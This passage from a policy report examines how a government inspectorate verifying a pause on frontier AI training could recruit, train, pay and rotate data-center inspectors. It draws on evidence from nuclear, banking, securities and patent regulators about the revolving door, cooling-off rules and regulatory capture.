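| Cloud companies | Hardware counts, job records, networks | A view inside customers' jobs; independence |
| Telecom and network operators | Tracing cables, recognizing traffic | Knowledge of AI software |
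| Universities | Reading training code, following checkpoints | Experience of very large clusters |
| Retired engineers | Difficult interviews, unusual explanations, teaching | Recent knowledge; perhaps willingness to travel |
| Nuclear and bank inspectors | Seals, evidence, interviews | Knowledge of clusters |

None of these groups can fully replace the frontier specialists, but together they could fill most of the other posts. The inspectorate would need to mix them at each site and teach each group what it lacks.

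### How nuclear inspectorates train their staff

The NRC takes up to about two years to train an engineer as a fully qualified reactor inspector. At the basic level, recruits study the regulations, work through set assignments and accompany experienced inspectors at a plant. A supervisor signs off on each task. Recruits who pass this level may carry out limited inspections under close supervision before they are fully qualified.

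At the next level, recruits specialize. Those who will inspect reactor operations take courses on a particular type of reactor at the NRC's training center in Chattanooga, Tennessee. They take written exams and practice on full-size control-room simulators, where instructors can stage an accident. At the end, a board of experienced staff questions each candidate in person, and the NRC certifies those who satisfy the board. Inspectors return for refresher courses.

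The IAEA trains its inspectors faster, partly because it mostly hires people with several years' experience in nuclear work. Its introductory course lasts about three months and includes a practice inspection at a nuclear facility. The course covers the agency's legal powers, radiation safety, measuring nuclear material, seals and cameras, and how to observe and ask questions. New inspectors then work alongside experienced colleagues and take further courses. The agency sends its inspectors to Los Alamos National Laboratory to practice measurements on real nuclear material, which few other places could let them handle.

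The two programs differ in length largely because the jobs differ. An IAEA inspector mainly checks that nothing is missing, while an NRC inspector judges whether a complicated plant is running safely. Counting chips and reconciling chip-hours resembles the IAEA's work. Judging whether an engineer has explained low utilization honestly is closer to the NRC's work and would take longer to learn.

### A course for cluster inspectors

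A course for cluster inspectors could borrow from both nuclear programs. Nobody has run such a course, so the durations below, in weeks, are estimates based on those two programs.

| Stage | Technician | Cluster engineer | Frontier specialist | New graduate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law, evidence, interviewing, electrical safety | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Work on a practice cluster | 4 | 10 | 3 | 20 |
| Supervised inspections | 8 | 16 | 6 | 52 |
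| Final examination | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 31 | 14 | 77 |

On the practice cluster, recruits would train a small model, save its checkpoints, measure its power use and calculate its total compute by hand. They would then examine jobs that instructors had set up, such as a reinforcement learning run disguised as a service for users. A cluster of 64 Nvidia H100 chips would cost about $2 million at 2025 prices, plus networking and power.

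A 64-chip cluster would fail too rarely to give trainees enough practice. At the rate of unplanned interruptions in Llama 3 training, it would have one about every 33 days. Instructors would have to cause faults on purpose and supplement them with real logs from large runs. They could also arrange practice at a national laboratory, much as the IAEA does at Los Alamos.

The final examination should include a mock inspection and an interview with a board. Instructors would hide a forbidden training run in some mock inspections and leave only innocent oddities, such as a crashed job or a mislabeled rack, in others. Candidates should lose marks for false accusations as well as for missed violations. If every exercise contained a violation, recruits would learn to expect one, but real inspections will mostly involve honest operators with untidy records. Frontier specialists could design the hidden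 runs. That work would resemble what UK AISI's red team does when it attacks AI models to find their weaknesses, and it might help retain specialists who would get bored checking logs.

Turnover makes training expensive. If a fifth of 40 cluster engineers left each year, the inspectorate would have to train eight replacements for 31 weeks each, so about five of the 40 would be in training at any time. Inspectors would also need a refresher whenever a site installed a new generation of chips.

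The first group would be the hardest to train, because no qualified cluster inspectors exist to supervise it. Former nuclear inspectors could teach inspection methods, and laboratory engineers could teach the technology. Trainees could inspect the government's own supercomputers first. Even then, a cluster engineer who waited six months to be hired and cleared would qualify more than a year after applying. A government that began recruiting only when developers agreed to a pause would have few qualified inspectors for most of the pause's first year.

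## Does the prospect of an industry job bias inspectors?

An inspector who has spent three years inside large clusters could probably get a job at an AI developer, and would know this when deciding whether to believe that developer's explanation for missing chip-hours. Research on other regulators suggests that the prospect of an industry job doesn't seem to make bank regulators or the government's securities lawyers more lenient on average. Patent examiners do favor the firms that later hire them, however, and an inspector's position is closer to that of a patent examiner.

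### Three accounts of the revolving door

In the most familiar account, officials do favors for firms they would like to work for. This requires no agreement between them. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) observe in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* that an official may just avoid annoying people whom they will soon ask for a job. A data center inspector might accept "inefficient software" as the reason for low utilization without asking to see the code.

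Other economists expect job prospects to make officials stricter. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) draws on two theoretical papers from 1995. In Che's model, officials build expertise because industry will later pay for it, and that expertise makes them enforce the rules more strictly. Officials in Salant's model enforce the rules strictly to show employers their competence. An inspector with these motives would look hard for a hidden reinforcement learning run, because finding it would demonstrate the inspector's skill to the engineers who hid it.

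Officials may also make their work needlessly complicated. *The revolving door*, by the legal scholar Zheng, proposes a "market expansion" theory, in which officials regulate in ways that increase demand for their own services. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) tests a similar idea called "regulatory schooling", in which officials favor complex rules because knowing them raises their later pay. An inspectorate could do this by requiring power baselines in a format that only former inspectors understood.

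| Account | What officials do in office | What a study should find |
|---|---|---|
| Favors | Go easy on likely employers | Softer decisions for the firms that later hire them; fewer moves to industry when enforcement is strict |
| Display of skill | Enforce the rules harder | Tougher records among the officials whom industry hires |
| Complexity | Favor elaborate rules and procedures | More moves both into and out of government when regulation is intense |

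These accounts are compatible. The same official could be strict with most firms to build a reputation, but lenient with the one that has a vacancy.

### Evidence that regulators stay strict

Lucca and colleagues collected about 34,000 CVs of current and former US bank regulators from a professional networking site and tracked their job moves between 1988 and 2013. They compared these moves with the number of severe formal orders that each agency issued to banks in each state and year. When enforcement was harsh, slightly more regulators left for the private sector, whereas fewer should have left if leniency earned people jobs. Many more people also joined the agencies, an increase about six times as large as the increase in departures.

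This fits the complexity account better than the favors account, but it is weak evidence for either. Harsh enforcement makes banks need advisers even when examiners are honest, and the number of orders doesn't measure how complex the rules are. The data also can't show whether a particular examiner went easy on the bank that later hired them. Lucca and colleagues call their evidence "admittedly naïve".

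Shive and Forster's *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017) examined financial firms that hired former regulators as executives or directors between 2001 and 2015. On the day a hire was announced, the firm's shares rose by an average of 0.6 percent relative to its industry. Investors might have expected either favors or expertise, so the rise alone is weak evidence for either explanation. But in the following quarter, the firm-specific part of its share price volatility fell by about 7.5 percent of its usual level, and the firm relied less on debt. Many firms seem to have hired former regulators to help them take fewer risks.

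Shive and Forster also found little sign that regulators reduced their activity or fines in the two years before and after such a hire. They could see only public enforcement, though, so they would have missed any quiet favors. The people they studied were far more senior than a typical inspector. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* cites their finding that 31 percent of 994 listed financial firms had a director or senior executive who had worked at the Federal Reserve or another financial regulator.

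The study of government lawyers by deHaan and colleagues comes closer to measuring individual decisions. It covers 336 trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent of the lawyers later joined private law firms. The study measures toughness by the damages the SEC won, whether a criminal case followed, and whether the lawyer charged the company's chief executive.

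Lawyers who later joined law firms won higher damages than those who didn't, and did no worse on the other two measures. Those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC had the toughest records. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile for such work, rather than one with a typical amount, was associated with 28 percent higher damages, a 6.8 percent increase in the likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 percent increase in the likelihood of a charge against the chief executive. This supports the idea that lawyers display their skill, though the best lawyers could also both win more and get better offers. deHaan and colleagues controlled for education and experience, and argue that the public got tougher enforcement from these lawyers either way.

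However, among lawyers bound for the specialist firms, those who worked in Washington, near the agency's leaders, were softer on some measures, as were those whose new firms employed many former SEC staff. The study also covers cases only after the SEC has filed charges. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, told The New York Times that current and former SEC staff had dealings with each other long before cases reached that stage. This is a serious gap in applying the study to cluster inspectors, because much of their discretion lies in deciding which discrepancies to drop.

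Senior officials show a similar pattern. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang found that federal regulators who move between government and industry oversee more rules and issue more enforcement actions than those who don't. But this compares different people, and ambitious people may be more active regardless of where they expect to work next. In *Revolving Elites* (2019), Cox and Thomas still judged the research on SEC staff inconclusive.

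### Evidence that officials favor future employers

Patent examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent. Law firms file most of the applications, and many examiners leave to work for those firms. The US patent office assigns applications almost at random within each specialist group, so an examiner can't pick easy ones from a favorite firm. Tabakovic and Wollmann used about 1.02 million applications from 2001 to 2015 and traced where the examiners later worked. They could therefore compare how the same examiner treated different firms, which wasn't possible in the studies of banks.

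Patent examiners' grant rates were 12.6 to 17.6 percent (8.5 to 11.9 percentage points) higher for firms that later hired them. The relative difference is larger for refusals, which are more like an inspector's adverse findings. These figures imply that examiners refused about 32 percent of applications from other firms but only 21 to 24 percent from their future employers. If inspectors treated a future employer the same way, they would report 13 to 15 adverse findings a year at a site that should produce 20.

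Tabakovic and Wollmann ran several tests of whether examiners had simply admired a firm's good applications and later wanted to work there. Examiners also granted 6.2 to 11 percent more patents to other firms in the same ZIP code as their later employer, although those firms never hired them. They favored firms near their old colleges, where they were likely to look for work, while examiners who stayed at the patent office did not. Admiration for good applications would not explain why leniency toward future employers averaged 7.4 percentage points in years of weak job growth and 16 points in years of strong growth.

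The favored patents also did worse on a common but rough measure of quality, with later patents citing them 21 to 27 percent less often. But the patents these examiners granted to everyone else were cited 6 to 9 percent more often than those their colleagues granted. They may have been better than average at the job, except when a possible employer was involved. Elisabeth Kempf found something similar at credit rating agencies, where analysts who later joined companies they had rated gave those companies slightly better ratings but were more accurate overall.

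Older evidence supports the same conclusion. Lucca and colleagues cite Jeffrey Cohen's 1986 study of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telephones. Commissioners who later took industry jobs voted more often in the industry's favor during their final year.

### Which setting is most like a data center?

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies could measure. An agency can be strict on average while some of its staff each go easy on one firm, and only the patent study was designed to detect that. The banking results therefore don't rule out favors by individual examiners.

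The future employer's interests also differ. A large SEC penalty falls on the accused company, not on the law firm that defends it, and a lawyer's reputation for large penalties may even bring that firm clients. An SEC lawyer can therefore be harsh without hurting a future employer. A patent law firm wants its applications to succeed. An AI developer under inspection would have an even more direct interest in the outcome, because an adverse finding could stop its training run.

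Inspectors would also have less opportunity than SEC lawyers to show their skill to future employers, because court results are public and inspection reports would be mostly confidential. The developer would know who had reported it, but its rivals would learn little about how good the inspector was, and nobody outside the site would hear of a discrepancy the inspector let pass. Publishing a summary of each inspection would give strict inspectors evidence of their work to show other employers.

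Bank examiners who work full time at one large bank seem to have the job most similar to a data center inspector's. Their future employer may well be the bank they examine, and there are few others of its size. None of these studies followed such examiners' decisions about the banks that later hired them. In one well-known case, the government's chief examiner at Riggs Bank in Washington advised against formal action over the bank's weak controls on money laundering, then went to work for the bank in 2002. One case can't show how often this happens, so the patent results are the best statistical guide to how an inspector is likely to behave.

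Some differences suggest the bias could be worse in AI. Patent examiners with two years' experience earned roughly $75,000 to $104,000 and could start at up to $160,000 as patent attorneys. By the earlier estimates, a frontier specialist's package at Anthropic is worth about four and a half times the ordinary federal cap. An examiner can also choose among dozens of law firms, while only a handful of companies train the largest models, so an inspector who offends one of them may lose a large part of the job market. Big firms may also attract the best-connected officials. Brezis and Cariolle found that, among the 20 biggest diversified US banks, the top five were more likely to hire regulators with a large stock of "bureaucratic capital", roughly the influence and knowledge an official builds up in office.

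Other differences between inspectors and patent examiners suggest less bias. Someone who left a developer to become an inspector has already turned down the industry's money. Concealing a broken pause commitment is also far more serious than granting a doubtful patent, and fewer people would do it. A rival developer might even want to hire an inspector who had caught its competitor, though that would give inspectors a new incentive to treat the competitor unfairly. It seems prudent to expect some leniency in doubtful cases, such as when a developer gives an odd explanation for a traffic spike, and very little in flagrant ones.

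An inspectorate needs to be most careful during hiring booms. The effect among patent examiners was about twice as large in good years, and bank regulators left more often when the economy grew. An inspectorate set up in late 2026 would start in a strong market for AI engineers, so it should have second inspectors recheck more of its closed cases than it would in a slump.

### Moves between government AI posts and AI companies

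People already move in both directions between AI companies and the government bodies that test their models. Some researchers at the American and British bodies came from AI companies, and the American body's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, joined Anthropic in 2025.

Officials from other parts of government have made similar moves. OpenAI hired former Army Secretary Dan Driscoll two months after he resigned, which a professor at American University thought could raise concerns about conflicts of interest (Rogelberg, 2026, *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*). Greg Barbaccia, the federal government's chief information officer, went back to his former employer, the data analysis company Palantir (Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley, 2026, *Greg Barbaccia to return to Palantir after leaving government*).

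The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, argues in *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (Dardari, 2026) that AI companies use the revolving door between government and industry to obtain lax regulation and lucrative contracts. That may be true of some appointments, but a list of job moves can't establish it. One would need to know what the officials decided in office and how they would have decided without the prospect of an industry job.

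The most systematic evidence on AI careers is the Brookings Institution's October 2026 study *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?*, which covers 27 former chief AI officers, the officials who oversee the use of AI inside federal agencies. According to the study, the post mostly reinforces people's existing careers rather than redirecting them. If inspectors followed the same pattern, engineers from AI developers would tend to return to developers, while those from national laboratories would tend to stay in public research. An inspectorate could then reduce future conflicts of interest by choosing where to recruit.

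A sample of 27 can show that a pattern is common, but only roughly how common. Suppose nine of 27 former officials had joined AI companies. If the 27 were a random sample of a much larger group, the true share could plausibly be between 19 and 52 percent. If they were nearly everyone who had ever left the post, the count would be accurate, but the next 27 might still behave differently. Many of the 27 former officials probably left because the administration changed, which would not be a typical reason for an inspector to leave.

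Such a study also can't show whether the job prospects biased anyone, because chief AI officers manage and buy AI systems rather than inspect developers. Even for inspectors, 27 careers would be too few. To reliably detect a bias as large as the smallest estimate in the patent study, a test would need about 440 comparable decisions on inspectors' future employers and another 440 on other firms. A 100-person inspectorate might take years to make that many, so it should record its decisions in a comparable form from the first day.

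### What cooling-off rules forbid

Section 207 of the federal criminal code, the general US law on former officials, restricts their contacts with the government more than their choice of employer. It permanently bars them from trying to influence the government on someone else's behalf about a specific matter, such as an investigation, on which they worked personally and substantially. For two years after they leave, the bar also covers specific matters that were under their responsibility in their last year in government. Senior officials may not lobby their old agency about anything for one year after leaving.

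An inspector could therefore join the inspected company right after leaving the inspectorate, as long as someone else handled the company's communications with it. When the SEC's enforcement chief, Robert Khuzami, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, he could not appear before the SEC for a year. But he could still advise colleagues behind the scenes, as POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* points out. A developer with something to hide would benefit greatly from a former inspector's private advice on which logs the inspectors actually read.

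Higher pay would bring more inspectors under the one-year rule. For staff outside the senior executive ranks, the rule generally applies to salaries starting at 86.5 percent of a pay rate that is $228,000 in 2026. That threshold is about $197,220, or $20 above the ordinary salary cap. The rule would therefore cover an inspector on critical position pay of $253,100 or $400,000, but not one paid at the cap.

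Section 208, the federal law that stops officials from handling matters that affect their own shares, also covers matters that affect a company with which they are negotiating for a job. An inspector who opened talks with a developer would have to stop inspecting it. But the law doesn't cover an inspector who merely hopes for an offer, and the patent examiners' leniency toward firms that never hired them suggests that such hopes can also bias decisions.

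Bank examiners face a stricter rule, which Congress passed in 2004 after the Riggs case. It covers senior examiners who had continuing, broad responsibility for a particular bank for at least two months of their last year. For one year after leaving, they may not accept pay from that bank or its parent company as an employee, officer, director or consultant. Anyone who breaks the rule risks a fine or an industry ban of up to five years. A resident inspector is in much the same position, so this rule would be the natural model. Sheila Bair, a former head of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, went further and called for a lifetime ban on regulators working for institutions they had regulated, according to PBS.

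There is less research on the effects of bans than debate about them. deHaan and colleagues expect that closing the revolving door would force the SEC to pay more or accept weaker recruits. Tabakovic and Wollmann, despite the bias they found, warn that a ban could deter talented people and remove a reason to work hard. Lucca and colleagues make a similar point about banking, where keeping staff has become harder. Of the regulators who started in 1988, 88 percent stayed at least three years, compared with 64 percent of those who started two decades later. Regulators with advanced degrees stayed about two years less than others. These warnings are all reasonable, but they are inferences from how people behaved without a new ban.

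Federal payroll records provide more direct evidence. Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao found that an unusual number of salaries are just below the level at which the one-year contact rule begins. In the agencies where the effect was strongest, about a third of regulators gave up around 5 percent of their potential pay to stay below it. At the current threshold, that is about $10,000 a year, even though the rule only limits whom they may contact. Regulators would presumably give up far more pay to avoid a rule against taking the job at all.

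### The price of a ban

A simple calculation gives the cost of a full employment ban. Suppose that an inspector serves for T years and then may not work for any AI developer for c years. A developer would pay I dollars a year, and the best permitted job pays F. The ban costs the inspector c(I − F) dollars. To make up for it during the posting, the inspectorate must pay an extra

c(I − F) / T

dollars a year. With an industry package of $600,000, a permitted job at $250,000, a one-year ban and a three-year posting, the extra pay is $350,000 / 3, or about $117,000 a year. The table uses the same two salaries for other combinations.

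| Length of ban | Two-year posting | Three-year posting | Five-year posting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | $88,000 | $58,000 | $35,000 |
| One year | $175,000 | $117,000 | $70,000 |
| Two years | $350,000 | $233,000 | $140,000 |

A ban costs more per year when postings are short, because the inspectorate has fewer years in which to compensate the recruit. Someone who stayed for two years would need two and a half times as much extra pay each year as someone who stayed for five. The figures are before tax and depend heavily on the industry pay package. With the earlier estimate for Anthropic, about $890,000 a year, a one-year ban after a three-year posting would cost $213,000 for each year of the posting. The formula also leaves out the experience lost during the ban, which matters because AI training changes quickly.

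For the ten frontier specialists in the earlier example, extra pay of $117,000 each would come to about $1.2 million a year. The 40 cluster engineers would each need less, about $86,000, because Google's package is smaller, at about $507,000 a year. Their extra pay would total $3.4 million, bringing the combined amount to $4.6 million, almost as much as closing the salary gap would cost.

A ban covering only the developer that the inspector had examined, as in banking, would be much cheaper because the inspector could join a competitor at once. If the competitor offered $550,000, the extra pay would fall to about $17,000 a year. The inspector would still have reason to please the competitor, but this is less dangerous if the inspector makes no decisions about that company. Inspectors who covered several developers would need protection from all of them.

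The inspectorate could also wait until inspectors leave and pay only those whom the ban affects, giving each $350,000 for the year in which they can't work for a developer. With ten specialists on three-year postings, about three would leave each year. If three-quarters of them wanted industry jobs, roughly the proportion of departing SEC lawyers who joined law firms, the payments would average about $875,000 a year instead of $1.2 million. The inspectorate would have to check that people claiming the money had real prospects in industry, and asking for a written job offer would encourage inspectors to look for one. A fixed payment to everyone who stays out of the industry for the year would avoid both problems but cost more.

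A one-year ban on taking industry jobs removes only part of the incentive to favor a future employer. If an inspector expects to earn $350,000 a year more in industry over the five years after leaving, the gain is $1.75 million. Waiting a year reduces that to $1.4 million, or four-fifths of the original incentive. The ban does make favors riskier for the inspector, since a year later the company may no longer need the inspector or may not return the favor. It also gives the inspectorate time to change passwords, sampling plans and anything else a former inspector could reveal. These seem better reasons for a short ban than making industry jobs unattractive.

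Disclosure is less burdensome. The SEC requires former staff to file a notice if they represent a client before the agency within two years of leaving. An inspectorate could ask former inspectors to report any job they take with a developer within a similar period, and publish the totals.

The inspectorate could also review an inspector's past decisions when the inspector leaves for a developer they inspected. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires credit rating agencies to do this when an analyst leaves for a company that the analyst helped to rate. A colleague would reopen the discrepancies that the inspector had closed at that developer during the year before leaving and check a sample against the original logs. This would take perhaps a few weeks of a cluster engineer's time, and inspectors would know throughout their posting that taking a job with the developer would trigger this review.

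## How long should an inspector stay at one site?

Even an inspector who doesn't want an industry job can grow lenient after years of working beside the same engineers. Regularly moving inspectors to new sites limits that risk but wastes much of what they have learned about the old ones.

That knowledge takes time to build. In 1983, GAO auditors interviewed 21 resident inspectors at American nuclear plants for *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors*. The residents generally said they had needed one to two years to feel comfortable at their current plant, though other estimates of the time needed to do the job effectively started at six months. Some said that after a couple of years they began to see patterns in faults they had first noted separately, and that these patterns led them to deeper problems. Similarly, a cluster inspector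 might notice gaps in the job records on the last weekend of every quarter. A single gap means little, but the repetition is suspicious, and a newcomer reading only this month's log would miss it.

Staying at one site also has drawbacks. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) describes "cultural capture", in which regulators come to share the values of the people they regulate and become less objective. GAO cites studies suggesting that regulators value relationships formed through repeated contact and may avoid decisions that could harm those relationships. A data center inspector would also have a practical reason to avoid giving offense, because engineers who resent one report may be slow to explain their code for the next.

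### Evidence that familiarity makes inspectors lenient

The most direct evidence comes from factories. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill studied nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at companies' suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had audited before. The audits were short visits, so the study can't show how much more lenient inspectors become over years of daily contact.

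Inspectors may become lenient quickly. In 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, why its supervisors had missed the dangers that led to the financial crisis. Beim's report described supervisors who deferred to the banks and were reluctant to press their concerns. One person told Beim's team that they saw capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. This is a single anecdote, but if it is at all typical, a five-year limit comes far too late to prevent capture.

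Some inspectors know the people they inspect before they take the job. In 2010, the Interior Department's inspector general reported that inspectors in the Lake Charles, Louisiana, office, which inspected offshore oil platforms, had accepted meals, hunting and fishing trips and tickets to sports events from companies they oversaw. Many of the inspectors and oil workers had known each other since childhood, and most of the inspectors had worked in the industry. Rotating inspectors between platforms would not have ended these friendships. In response, the department told inspectors to stay away from facilities where relatives or close friends worked, and from former employers for two years. An AI inspectorate would probably hire many of its technicians from towns near data centers, so it would need a similar rule.

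The best statistical study of a change of inspectors is *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca and colleagues. State and federal examiners take turns at many American banks on a schedule fixed in advance, so their ratings of the same bank can be compared. Federal examiners lowered ratings about twice as often as state examiners. States whose examiners were more lenient than the federal ones had more bank failures.

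This is strong evidence that who inspects matters, but weaker evidence about the effect of time at a site, because the study compared agencies and did not track how long each examiner had known a bank. It attributed the difference mainly to state regulators' concern for the local economy, and partly to their smaller resources. A resident inspector could feel the same kind of pressure, even in the first month, in a county that depends on a data center for jobs and taxes. The study therefore supports bringing in inspectors from elsewhere more than it supports any particular limit on a posting.

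### How the nuclear limit grew from three years to ten

The NRC has more experience with this question than any other American agency. When it began posting resident inspectors in 1978, it limited them to three years at a plant. It raised the limit to five years in 1981, to seven in the late 1990s and to ten in September 2025.

Money and vacancies contributed to every increase in how long residents could stay at one site. According to *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (Callan, 1997), high inflation and mortgage rates were making residents hard to recruit in 1981. GAO adds that the NRC had concluded by then that objectivity was not a problem. A later two-year suspension of the five-year rule was expected to save $1.75 million, and the NRC (1998) kept the seven-year limit because of its budget. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025),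 the memorandum recording the latest change, gives "continued difficulty in staffing" as the reason. Hanson (2025) wrote in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* that requiring residents to move at least every seven years made the posts hard to fill and keep filled.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) reports that the NRC's staff also argued that other safeguards would detect any loss of objectivity. Those safeguards are fairly demanding. Under NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, each resident spends at least a week a year inspecting another site. A manager should watch every inspector at work once a year, and must record a judgment of the inspector's objectivity in the annual review. Among other things, the manager asks whether the inspector independently checks what the company says. Hostility to the company counts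 against an inspector as much as favoritism. The NRC (2022) also discourages residents from attending social activities that involve plant employees, and requires them to disclose any earlier relationships with plant staff or contractors.

The NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), in force since July, limits resident inspectors to ten years at one site and allows exceptions with a senior official's approval. It also discourages moves within the first four years. An inspector can normally return to a former site only after four years elsewhere.

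The staff could point to other agencies to support looser limits. According to NRC's *Benchmarking*, the Energy Department's site representatives have no limit and mostly stay at one facility for their whole careers. In 2022, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees nuclear weapons plants, dropped its guideline of three to five years because it considered filling the posts more important. The staff concluded that none of the other agencies worried about objectivity. But the comparison covered only five agencies and left out the bank regulators, which rotate examiners to protect their objectivity. Agencies that don't worry about objectivity are also unlikely to have measured it.

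The longer limit came just as the NRC was reducing outside checks. In March 2026, the NRC adopted changes that, together with other recent and proposed ones, cut routine inspection hours by 38 percent, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Each plant keeps at least two residents, but the American Nuclear Society's *NRC adopts ROP updates* reports that regional inspectors are expected to visit less often. Either change might be safe alone, but together they leave more of the judgment to the people who have been at the plant longest, so an AI inspectorate should avoid making both at once.

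For most residents, though, the limit may matter less than turnover. In November 1997, when the five-year rule was still in place, Callan found that the average resident had been at their current plant for 1.4 years and the average senior resident for 2.1. More than a fifth of residents had left the program that year. If a plant takes one to two years to learn, many residents were still learning theirs. Strict relocation rules can make turnover worse. When the NRC first assigned regional inspectors to live near plants, 17 percent of its reactor inspectors left within a year, up from 3.5 percent the year before.

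### Limits for bank examiners and chemical weapons inspectors

Bank regulators set shorter stays. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, moves the lead examiner of each large bank to a different bank every five years, according to GAO's *Big Bank Regulators at Risk of Influence* (2019). The Federal Reserve also has a five-year rule for comparable staff. These examiners can often change banks without changing cities, so rotation is far easier for them than for a nuclear resident inspector.

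The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) rotates the examiners who lead its inspections, but not the case managers who oversee large banks, often from off site. American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* reports that several FDIC examiners told GAO in 2024 that managers had overruled their assessments without consulting them or giving adequate support. GAO recommended rotating the case managers, the FDIC disagreed, and the recommendation was still open in June 2026. An AI inspectorate could easily make the same mistake if it moved its residents regularly but let one headquarters official decide every case about one developer for 15 years.

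Rotation can also give an agency false confidence. In 2019, GAO found that the Comptroller's office used only two factors to judge its risk of capture: how often examiners rotated and the tone of its media coverage. It did not consider staff moving between the office and the banks. Examiners also didn't have to record the discussions with banks that led to important decisions. GAO made nine recommendations, and the office agreed with one.

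The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical sites around the world, limits how long people work for it rather than how long they inspect one site. Professional staff may normally serve for seven years in total, because its member states want a "non-career organisation" (OPCW, 2025). The rule also regularly opens posts to candidates from other countries. But it forces out at least a seventh of the staff each year on average, or about 14 in every 100, however good they are.

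The number of exceptions the OPCW has made shows the damage to its expertise. States have destroyed the chemical weapons stockpiles they declared, so few people still learn to handle such weapons, and departing specialists are hard to replace. The organization adopted a decision on rehiring former inspectors in 2022. In 2023, it allowed up to ten staff to stay for up to three extra years. Some member states blocked a broader plan to rehire former staff that year because they feared it would further disadvantage under-represented regions, according to a report by the OPCW (2023). The organization adopted another decision on rehiring inspectors in 2024, when OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024) cited the need to keep "chemical weapons-specific expertise". In March 2025, it adopted a broader plan that lets up to 20 former staff serve a second seven-year term, normally after three years away.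 It will review the policy in 2027.

A limit of this kind would suit an AI inspectorate badly. Every inspector would have to look for a new job by a known date, and the best offers would come from developers. Rehiring would help less than it does at the OPCW, because someone who had spent three years away from large clusters would have to relearn much of the work. An inspectorate can instead limit how long inspectors stay at one site while still offering them a career.

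### What a short posting costs

If a qualified newcomer needs nine months to learn a cluster well enough to inspect it alone, a two-year posting provides 15 fully useful months out of 24, or 62.5 percent. A five-year posting provides 51 out of 60, or 85 percent. The table gives the same calculation for other cases. Eighteen months is the middle of the range that nuclear residents reported.

| Length of posting | Six months to learn | Nine months to learn | Eighteen months to learn |
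|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 75% | 62.5% | 25% |
| Three years | 83% | 75% | 50% |
| Five years | 90% | 85% | 70% |
| Seven years | 93% | 89% | 79% |
| Ten years | 95% | 92.5% | 85% |

If a new inspector takes nine months to become fully capable, extending a posting from two years to five raises the share of it that the inspector spends fully capable by 22.5 percentage points, and going from five to ten adds only 7.5. To have one fully capable inspector on duty at all times, the inspectorate must pay for 1.6 people with two-year postings or about 1.18 with five-year ones. At the ordinary federal pay cap of $197,200, two-year postings cost about $84,000 more per year for each post than five-year ones, before moving expenses. These figures overstate the loss because they treat a newcomer as useless for nine months, when a technician can count chips in the first week.

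The table leaves out the harm from familiarity, so it always favors the longer posting. A simple model can include it. Suppose an inspector takes L years to learn the site, is fully effective at that point, and then loses a fraction d of that effectiveness each year. The average over the whole posting is highest when the posting lasts

√(L² + 2L/d) years.

With nine months of learning (L = 0.75), the best length is 8.7 years if the loss from familiarity (d) is 2 percent a year, 5.5 years if it is 5 percent and 3.9 years if it is 10 percent. For a nuclear plant that takes 18 months to learn, the NRC's ten years would be best if the loss were about 3 percent a year. Nobody seems to have measured d for resident inspectors, and if Beim's interviewee was right, much of the loss may come in the first month. Still, under the formula, two years is best only if the loss is as high as about 44 percent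 a year. Five years seems a reasonable starting point for a data center.

Rapid changes in hardware weaken the case for long postings. Nvidia now releases new data center chips about once a year, and developers install them alongside or in place of old ones. Suppose a site gets major new equipment every two years, and an inspector who already works there needs three months to learn it. Two such changes during a five-year posting would cut its useful share from 85 to 75 percent. A two-year posting that starts with the new equipment would stay at 62.5 percent. If each change instead required the full nine months that a new inspector needs, the five-year posting's useful share would fall to 55 percent, below that of the two-year posting.

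That is unlikely, because much of what an inspector knows about a site would still apply after the chips were replaced. The inspector would have to record new power baselines and perhaps trace a new network, but the building, the staff and the operator's record-keeping habits would mostly stay the same.

A hardware change is a natural time to replace an inspector, because the current inspector's experience is about to become somewhat less useful. It is also a good time for the site to cheat, since thousands of chips enter and leave the building within weeks, and the departing inspector knows best what was there before. The successor should therefore arrive before the new equipment, and the old inspector should leave only after both have checked the new inventory.

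### Checks that don't require anyone to move

In 1983, GAO advised the NRC to encourage moves without requiring them and to use other checks on objectivity. The NRC had estimated that a move would cost a resident an average of $7,700, roughly $25,000 in today's money. Some regional offices were already sending supervisors to plants every month instead of every quarter, assigning them to different residents every three years, or lending residents to other plants for about two weeks. Most of the residents GAO interviewed liked the idea of temporary assignments elsewhere. One said it was hard to judge how clean a plant should be without seeing others. A cluster inspector who has seen only one site will have the same difficulty judging utilization or failure rates.

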